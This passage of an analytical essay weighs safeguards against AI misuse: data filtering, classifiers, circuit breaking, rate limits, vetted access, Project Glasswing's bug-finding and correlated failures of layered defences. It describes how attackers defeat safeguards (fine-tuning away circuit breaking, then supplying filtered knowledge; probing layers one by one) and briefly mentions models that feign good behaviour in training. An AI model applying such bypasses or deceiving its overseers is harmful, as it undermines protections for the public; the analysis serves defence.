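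The backdoor result therefore shows that a training set isn't necessarily safe just because only a tiny share of it is harmful, particularly if someone chose the harmful documents deliberately, but it doesn't show that 250 missed virology papers would teach a model to help make a weapon.

Dilution also takes much more computation than filtering. Cutting the harmful share to a fifth of its original level by adding clean text requires a training set five times as large, and about five times the training computation for a model of the same size. A filter that removed four-fifths of the harmful documents would cut the share by about as much while also reducing the number of harmful documents. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

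## Deployment records: what happens to misuse as use grows

Even if harmless text doesn't dilute dangerous knowledge during training, a developer might hope that ordinary use dilutes misuse after release. Most people use a language model for work, study or conversation, so harmful requests may be a tiny share of the total. But the amount of misuse depends on more than that share:

harmful requests = misuse rate × total requests.

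Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful. A service that receives 10 million requests a day then gets 100 harmful ones. If it grows to a billion requests a day and the rate stays the same, it gets 10,000. To keep the number at 100, the rate would have to fall to one in 10 million. The number of harmful requests therefore grows with use unless the rate falls at least as fast as use rises.

The misuse rate could rise or fall as use grows. The first users of a new model may include an unusually large share of people testing its limits, in which case later growth would lower the rate. But a popular model may attract criminals who have read about how others used it.

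### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

Security researchers keep good records of a similar pair of numbers, how many software flaws people report and how many attackers go on to exploit. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security firm VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), lists 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws recorded in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Compared with the previous six months, recorded flaws rose by 45% and newly exploited flaws by 10%, so the percentage fell by about a quarter even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by about 45.

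Recording then sped up. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 recorded flaws for the year, 46% above the original forecast. By 9 November the total had reached 93,450, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is more than double the pace of 2025. If the exploited share stayed at 1.4%, about 1,300 of these flaws would be exploited.

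These figures concern software flaws, and misuse of AI models may behave differently. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication has barely changed. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, in line with Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Attackers probably have limited time and need only a few good flaws, so most of the extra ones went unused, at least at first, as dilution would predict. But a harmful request to a model is already an attempt, rather than an opportunity that attackers may ignore, and new users can bring harmful intentions of their own.

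Garrity also cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public, so some of the flaws recorded in 2026 may be counted as exploited later.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before release, but a popular model may answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a small test to estimate how risky the worst requests will be after release.

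For each test request, their method measures the probability of a harmful answer, even if that probability is far too low for a failure to appear in the test. The researchers could compute this probability for a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

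Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The curve is

−log Q(n) = K/n^k,

where the test results determine K and k.

Suppose that one test request in ten has more than a 1 in 100 million (10^−8) chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 100 has more than a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent halves when the requests are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one request in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance, one in 10,000 has more than a 10% chance, and one in 100,000 has more than a 32% chance. A test of 100 requests would almost certainly show no harmful answers, but among 100,000 requests, the developer should expect about one that gets a harmful answer more than 32% of the time.

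The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of tests, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

A simpler method, which extrapolated from typical requests instead of the riskiest ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look ready for release.

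The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, far less than the increase from a thousand requests to billions. The researchers also simulated these deployments instead of using real traffic, in which attackers would adapt their requests to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest running the method on live traffic as well, so that the developer could notice a rising maximum before a failure occurs. Live traffic also includes new kinds of requests, so the forecast would be less likely to rely on an outdated test.

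### What developers' misuse reports leave out

Forecasts need checking against what happens after release, and developers hold most of the records. They publish mainly case studies. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. For its August 2025 report, Anthropic chose cases that a dedicated team had investigated in depth, and judged that these cases "likely reflect" wider patterns. OpenAI's reports from 2025 and 2026 also describe individual operations.

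A typical case study describes who the users seemed to be, what they tried to do and how the company stopped them, usually by banning their accounts. It does not report how many similar users the company missed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. People who hide well are less likely to be caught, so the cases are not a random sample of misuse.

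Some reports give totals, and one of the larger collections is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) highlights that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware. But this is a percentage of banned accounts, and without the number of active accounts, nobody outside the company can work out how common malware writing is among Claude's users.

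A rise in bans would be just as hard to interpret, because the misuse rate could have risen or fallen. Suppose a company bans 800 accounts one year and 1,200 the next, while its number of users doubles. If it catches 40% of misusing accounts in both years, their number rises from 2,000 to 3,000, and the misuse rate falls by a quarter. If better detection raises the share it catches from 40% to 60%, the number stays at 2,000 and the rate halves. If detection gets worse, misuse may have grown faster than use.

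A lack of reported cases is also ambiguous. The misuse in the September 2026 report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Only one case, about distillation, involved the more capable Fable and Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may well have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two months of the period the report covered, and Anthropic may not yet have found or finished investigating misuse of it.

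Case reports can show that a kind of misuse has happened, how people got past a safeguard, and the minimum number of cases. But a company that looks harder will find more cases, so the reports can't show whether misuse is rising, what share of use it makes up, or whether one company has a bigger problem than another. They therefore neither support nor refute the claim that growth dilutes misuse.

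To test that claim, outsiders would need the number of requests or active accounts, the share the company checked, and the share of misuse its checks catch. Even the company may struggle to measure the last. If one conversation in a million is harmful, it would have to examine about 100 million randomly chosen conversations to find 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Anthropic has automated tools that summarise large volumes of conversations to find patterns of misuse, but when misuse is this rare, a tool's errors can easily outnumber the cases it finds.

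### Limits on who uses a model and how much

A developer can also limit scale deliberately with a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an account limited to 100 attempts a day has about a 1% chance of success each day. People can get around the limit by using many accounts. Someone with 50 accounts has a 39% chance each day, and the operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500.

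Rate limits therefore work better with identity checks, which make new accounts harder to obtain and bans harder to evade. But identity checks don't reveal what a person intends, and they burden honest users.

In a staged release, the developer lets a small group use the model before everyone else, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the first group had only two weeks. That may be enough time to find a serious problem with the model, but not to fix much of the software it could attack. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws, and this restriction has no fixed end.

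Developers can also restrict what people receive from a model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use the company's strongest model to scan their own code. Customers receive descriptions of flaws and suggested patches, but can't prompt the model directly to write an exploit. A person has to approve every patch. An attacker could still use a list of flaws in someone else's code, so the company's checks on who owns the code are important.

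Vetted access and restricted outputs are meant to remove harmful requests while keeping useful ones, so they can lower the misuse rate as well as the number of misuse cases.

### Project Glasswing: finding flaws faster than people fix them

The largest trial of restricted access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, instead of releasing it to the public. It wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability.

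Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that defenders at the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The hard part was now checking, reporting and patching them.

The web browser Firefox is the best example of success. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering out mistaken reports. Mozilla also had engineers to check the reports and write the fixes, and many volunteer projects lack such engineers.

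Progress has been slower across open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the dashboard's figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
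| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, because reports arrived faster than fixes.

Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic says this human review is the step that limits the pace, and some confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. The company had also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Some of these findings may be false alarms.

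VulnCheck considers the results a failure. It counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 of them added between early September and early November, while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic includes every patch it knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which Cornelißen thinks may explain its sharp tone.

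VulnCheck's point about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. So a 94.2% confirmation rate among reviewed findings doesn't mean maintainers will find 94.2% of all reports useful.

More checking can produce reports that maintainers act on, as smaller scanning efforts show. Cornelißen's scanning service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence a maintainer could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Such checking takes time, which limits how many flaws a scanning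 effort can report before the window closes.

VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a defender found these flaws and reported them privately, often with time for a fix before publication. A successful programme would produce a low rate of exploitation, so the low rate is little evidence of what attackers would have done with the same model.

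### How long a restriction can last

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can get something similar elsewhere. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail private ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. It based this on when the best private models had reached the score of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index.

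The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with the private models and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

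If a lag of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive in October or November 2026. But the model showed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. That goes too far if defenders make good use of the time before attackers get a comparable model. Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of security bugs in one month, and attackers who get one later can't use those bugs against people who have updated their browsers.

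For open-source software as a whole, six or seven months looks far too short. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about three a day. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 would take almost four years. It may take less time, since some reports are mistaken or duplicates and Anthropic doesn't know of every patch. But the calculation also leaves out the thousands of possible flaws that nobody has yet reviewed.

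A patch also protects only the people who install it, and until they do, it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Anthropic found that its own models could also turn patches into exploits. The time between publishing a fix and installing it has therefore become more dangerous, and developers of open-weight models can't reduce that danger by blocking accounts.

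### The case for wide access

The best argument for wide access is that defenders use AI too. In the earlier comparison with ventilation, harmless conversations did nothing for the victim of a successful misuse. But a defender who uses a model to find and fix a software flaw can prevent an attack on someone who has never used it. Garrity judges that giving defenders more advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

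Suppose every million users include ten attackers, who each cause $100,000 of damage, and 1,000 defenders, who each prevent $2,000. The attackers cause $1 million of damage and the defenders prevent $2 million, so access brings a net benefit of $1 million. Doubling the number of users doubles both the damage and the net benefit.

This argument depends on whether defenders prevent more harm than attackers add, not on attackers being only 0.001% of users. If each defender prevented just $500 of damage, they would prevent $500,000 in total, and wider access would be a net loss even with the same share of attackers.

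Glasswing suggests that defenders sometimes need other help more than they need access to a model. If maintainers are already behind, giving thousands more people a tool for finding flaws may mainly add to their backlog of unfixed flaws. Help with writing and testing patches should do more good. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for this purpose. Wide access could still help the many organisations that need to protect their own systems but would never qualify as partners in a restricted programme.

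Society can also absorb some misuse. Bengio and colleagues treat the ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm as the last layer of defence, after the technical safeguards. A bank can refund a customer who loses money to a scam, and a company can restore its files from a backup after an attack. If a model brings large benefits to ordinary users, accepting some losses of this kind may be reasonable, just as people accept some fraud in order to have credit cards.

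### Harms where one success is enough

That reasoning works best for losses that are small, separate and recoverable. Suppose one kind of misuse causes 10,000 losses of $1,000 each year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases. An insurer can predict the first quite accurately and cover it from premiums. The second causes no loss in most years, but the disaster would cost more than most insurers could pay, and if it were an engineered pandemic, no payment could undo it.

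Defenders also have fewer advantages in biology than in software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers within days. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and manufacture, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Wide access to a model with virology capabilities could speed up vaccine research, but the vaccine might still come too late for many of the people an attack would reach first.

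Deployment records offer little reassurance about this kind of harm. If growth in use doubled the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, the chance of 20 years passing without one would fall only from 98% to 96%. Even two decades without a disaster would therefore be little evidence that the risk hadn't doubled.

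## Whether the layers fail independently and whether to rank them

If one successful attempt can cause a disaster, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts may still not be enough. Developers therefore combine several safeguards and hope that each will stop what the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same requests.

### Layers that add and layers that multiply

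In a room, ventilation and air cleaning add together in the denominator of C = E/(Q + ηF). In the earlier example, one air cleaner lowered the pollutant from 100 to 33 µg/m³. A second identical cleaner would lower it only to 20, and a third to 14.

AI safeguards usually act one after another on the same request, so a harmful request has to get past all of them. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Each additional layer like these would cut the remaining misuse by another factor of ten.

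A shared weakness changes this completely. Suppose 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that defeats all three safeguards, and each safeguard independently misses 10% of the rest. The share that gets through is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.051,

or about 5.1%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.01%. Each safeguard now misses 14.5% of harmful requests overall, but if those misses were independent, only 0.3% would get past all three. Most of the damage therefore comes from the overlap. Two particle filters in the same air duct have a similar problem with formaldehyde, which passes through both.

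Extra layers also affect harmless requests. Suppose two independent classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If either can block a request, only 1% of harmful requests get through, but false alarms almost double to 0.2%. If both must flag a request to block it, false alarms fall to one in a million, but 19% of harmful requests get through. A second classifier therefore reduces misuse only if it can block requests that the first one missed.

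### Why separately built layers fail together

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines what happens when AI models write software, defend it and test it for flaws. The paper uses a formula that applies equally well to two safeguards:

joint miss rate = miss rate of A × miss rate of B + covariance.

The covariance measures how far the two safeguards' miss rates rise and fall together across kinds of request. It is zero if the miss rates are unrelated, and positive if both tend to be high for the same kinds of request.

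Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests in common languages and 50% of those in a rare language, and a tenth of all harmful requests are in the rare language. Each safeguard misses 5.9% overall, so if their failures were independent, 0.35% of harmful requests would get past both. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because the rare language is hard for both safeguards, even if neither affects the other.

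Decades ago, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. They found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Ghanem, two studies in 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of requests in common languages and 19% in rare ones, and another does the reverse. If the two kinds of request are equally frequent, each safeguard misses 10% overall, but only 0.19% of requests get past both, compared with 1% if the safeguards failed independently. Choosing layers that are good at different things can therefore work better than choosing them independently.

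Buying the layers from different companies doesn't guarantee that the layers will fail independently. Ghanem points out that, under an established standard for checking software, the checker should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions while using the same underlying model, or models trained on much of the same public text.

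In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to measure how similar the answers were. If two answers share patterns, a program can store them in less space together than separately. They adjusted for the mix of characters in each answer, then tested whether this similarity predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated sets of exam questions.

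The researchers scored shared mistakes on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for pairs of models with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference on its own, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends. After accounting for meaning and ability, the researchers found a modest correlation with compression, −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten sets of questions but clear on only four.

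Choosing a dissimilar model for the second layer may therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance. The study used exam questions, whereas attackers look for inputs that defeat every safeguard. A developer could test more directly whether the layers fail independently by running two classifiers on the same attacks and comparing the share that both miss with the product of their separate miss rates.

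A layer that works differently from a language model is less likely to share the model's blind spots. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. An attacker who gets past a chatbot's classifiers by disguising a question still has to order the same sequence.

Attackers can also work on the layers one at a time. Suppose it takes ten tries on average to find a way past each of three safeguards. An attacker who has to defeat all three at once needs about 1,000 tries. But if the system's response shows which safeguard blocked the request, and each method keeps working once found, about 30 tries are enough. Developers can make this harder by having the system give the same response whichever safeguard blocks a request.

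### Failures that alignment methods share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to alignment, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm themselves. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If the methods always fail at the same time, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%.

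One paper compared seven safety methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on, respectively, ratings from people, ratings from another AI system, and answers from a weaker model. All three could fail under five of the seven conditions, including when a model learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved and when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

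Some pairs overlapped much less, such as debate and representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal numbers that a model uses to represent ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that only one of the seven conditions, a model behaving well in training but dangerously in new situations, clearly threatens both methods. Nobody yet knows whether the two methods would work well together in practice.

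These are judgments by the researchers, who call the analysis exploratory. Two methods that could both fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail at the same time, so the comparison can't be used to calculate the covariance of their failures. But their advice to favour methods with different weaknesses makes sense. If an existing layer misses 10%, a second that misses the same 10% adds nothing, while an independent layer that misses 30% reduces the total missed to 3%.

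### Combining data filtering with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues tested such a combination by adding circuit breaking, a form of representation engineering, to their filtered models. Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable parameters at several points in a finished model. Training aims to keep the model's internal numbers much as they were when it processes harmless text, and to make them unrelated to their original values when it processes text about the dangerous subject, so that the rest of the model can't use them.

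The researchers tried two versions of circuit breaking, which the table treats together.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sample questions and answers in the request | Some protection | More protection | Strong protection |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resisted longest | Failed much sooner | Similar to filtering alone, perhaps slightly better |
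| An abstract containing the answer in the request | Failed | Resisted | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning plus the abstract | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Combining filtering with circuit breaking also protected the model better than filtering alone when attackers altered its internal numbers directly. The combination performed best overall across the separate attacks because the two safeguards have different weaknesses. Filtering leaves the model able to use new information, and circuit breaking, which interferes with that ability, is easy to undo.

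The last row shows the limit of this approach. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies what the filter removed. An attacker needs only these two known techniques, in that order. Multiplying the protection each safeguard gives against a single attack would therefore make the pair look much stronger than it is.

This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, an outsider can still supply the abstract but can't undo the circuit breaking first. The company can also put a classifier in front of the model. A request that contains a long extract from a virology paper may be easier to detect than a short question, which would make the classifier a good complement to data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues did not test that combination.

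### Two rules from safety engineering

People often confuse two rules in safety engineering. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection. The hierarchy of controls, which comes from workplace safety, ranks protections in much the same order as the product-safety guide, with removal of the hazard first, then barriers, then rules. The full version also includes substitution, which means replacing the hazard with something safer. *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, a blog post that applies the hierarchy to software, puts substitution between removal and physical barriers.

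Another blog post, *hierarchy of controls*, reports that the US Chemical Safety Board recommended the ranking after chemicals accidentally mixed in Atchison, Kansas. The advice covers deliveries where a worker could make the wrong connection. A plant could stop using one of the chemicals, fit connectors that match only the right tank, or write clearer instructions.

Suppose a plant keeps two chemicals that are dangerous to mix. A warning sign, a checklist and a training course would count as three layers, but all three depend on the same tired worker remembering the instructions, and none would move the plant up the hierarchy. If the plant stopped keeping one of the chemicals, it would need no second layer to prevent mixing.

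For AI, the case for ranking the layers starts with doubts about the word "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) suggests that guardrails may be too simple a way to think about controlling AI risks, and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed strategies. The hierarchy of controls supplies some of that detail. A guardrail on a road can stop a car that has left its lane, but straightening the bend makes the car less likely to leave it. Calling data filters, classifiers and terms of use all "guardrails" hides such differences.

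The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends defence in depth because no current technical safeguard reliably prevents harm in every context. This means layering independent safeguards so that others can still work when one fails. The report compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together can greatly reduce infections. The layers include measures outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack.

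The infection example is persuasive partly because those measures work in different ways. A poorly fitting mask doesn't weaken a vaccine. Three classifiers trained on similar examples would tend to miss the same things, like three masks with the same gap. The report's definition includes independence, but the number of safeguards doesn't indicate whether a developer has achieved it.

A developer can follow both rules by using the hierarchy to decide where to start and defence in depth as a reason to add further measures. The rules conflict when money is limited. A developer might have to choose between a better data filter and a second classifier, and under the hierarchy the filter would come first. But that ranking rests on the assumption that a hazard stays removed. A worker is unlikely to bring a banned chemical back to the plant, whereas someone misusing a model may deliberately supply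 the information its developer removed. The developer therefore has to judge each measure by what it adds to the others, which depends on how people will access the model.

### How the order changes with the type of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders can't use at all to models released with their weights, data and code. Three cases are enough to show how the available layers change.

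| Layer | Open-weight model | Public closed model | Closed model for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Works until someone restores or supplies the knowledge | Works unless the user supplies the knowledge | May remove knowledge that users need |
| Circuit breaking | Anyone can undo it by fine-tuning | Stays if customers can't fine-tune | Stays if customers can't fine-tune, but may hinder legitimate work |
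| Classifiers | Optional for whoever runs the model | Can check every request and answer | Can check everything, with looser rules for approved work |
| Bans and rate limits | Not available on copies people run themselves | Available, but users can open new accounts | More effective because new accounts are harder to get |
| Vetting | Possible only before the weights are public | Limited | Central |
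| Later repairs | People can keep using the old version | Apply to everyone | Apply to everyone |

A simple calculation shows why the preferred order changes. Suppose a model with no safeguards would cause 100 units of harm. A data filter halves the harm, a classifier lets 5% of harm through, and vetting keeps out 90% of the people who would misuse the model. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

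| Release | Harm without data filtering | Harm with data filtering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Public closed, with a classifier | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Vetted users, with a classifier | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The filter works equally well in all three cases, but it has much less harm left to prevent when other safeguards are working.

For an open-weight model, data filtering should usually come first, because the developer can't rely on the people who run the model to use a classifier. Circuit breaking or similar training can add some protection against people who don't know how to fine-tune. But Bengio and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo methods that suppress a finished model's knowledge. Hosting sites can also take down versions that people have altered for harmful purposes, making those versions harder for casual users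 to find.

This order assumes that filtering works for the hazard in question. Filtering is more promising for specialised virology than for hacking, where Moonshot's attempt to remove the ability left most of it in place. If a model is too dangerous and the developer can't remove the capability, the best remaining option is to keep the weights private. Releasing them later, after defenders have had time to prepare, is a weaker alternative.

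For a public closed model, classifiers should usually come first for dual-use knowledge because they can respond to context, which a broad data filter can't. It still makes sense to filter out text that has little legitimate use, since running the filter takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues also see a role for data filtering in closed models because classifiers are unlikely to stop every attack. If an attacker gets past the classifier, a model that never learned the filtered facts may still be unable to help.

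If a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, its classifiers can still check requests and answers even when the built-in safeguards no longer work. The company can also screen the training examples that customers upload, which it could not do after releasing the weights.

When only vetted users have access to a model, such as the staff of a vaccine laboratory, checking who they are and monitoring their work should come before broad data filtering. Classifiers are still useful because a trusted employee can misuse the model and an outsider can steal an employee's password. Classifiers can allow the laboratory's approved research while blocking work it has no reason to do.

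Stolen weights would defeat vetting and classifiers together, because a thief could run the model without either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop the most capable attackers. If the example includes a 1% chance each year that someone steals the vetted model and causes the full 100 units of harm, the expected harm rises from 0.5 to about 1.5 units, two-thirds of it from theft. Data filtering would halve the total to about 0.75, a reduction three times as large as when theft was not counted. Better security for the weights could achieve a similar reduction without depriving the laboratory of any knowledge.
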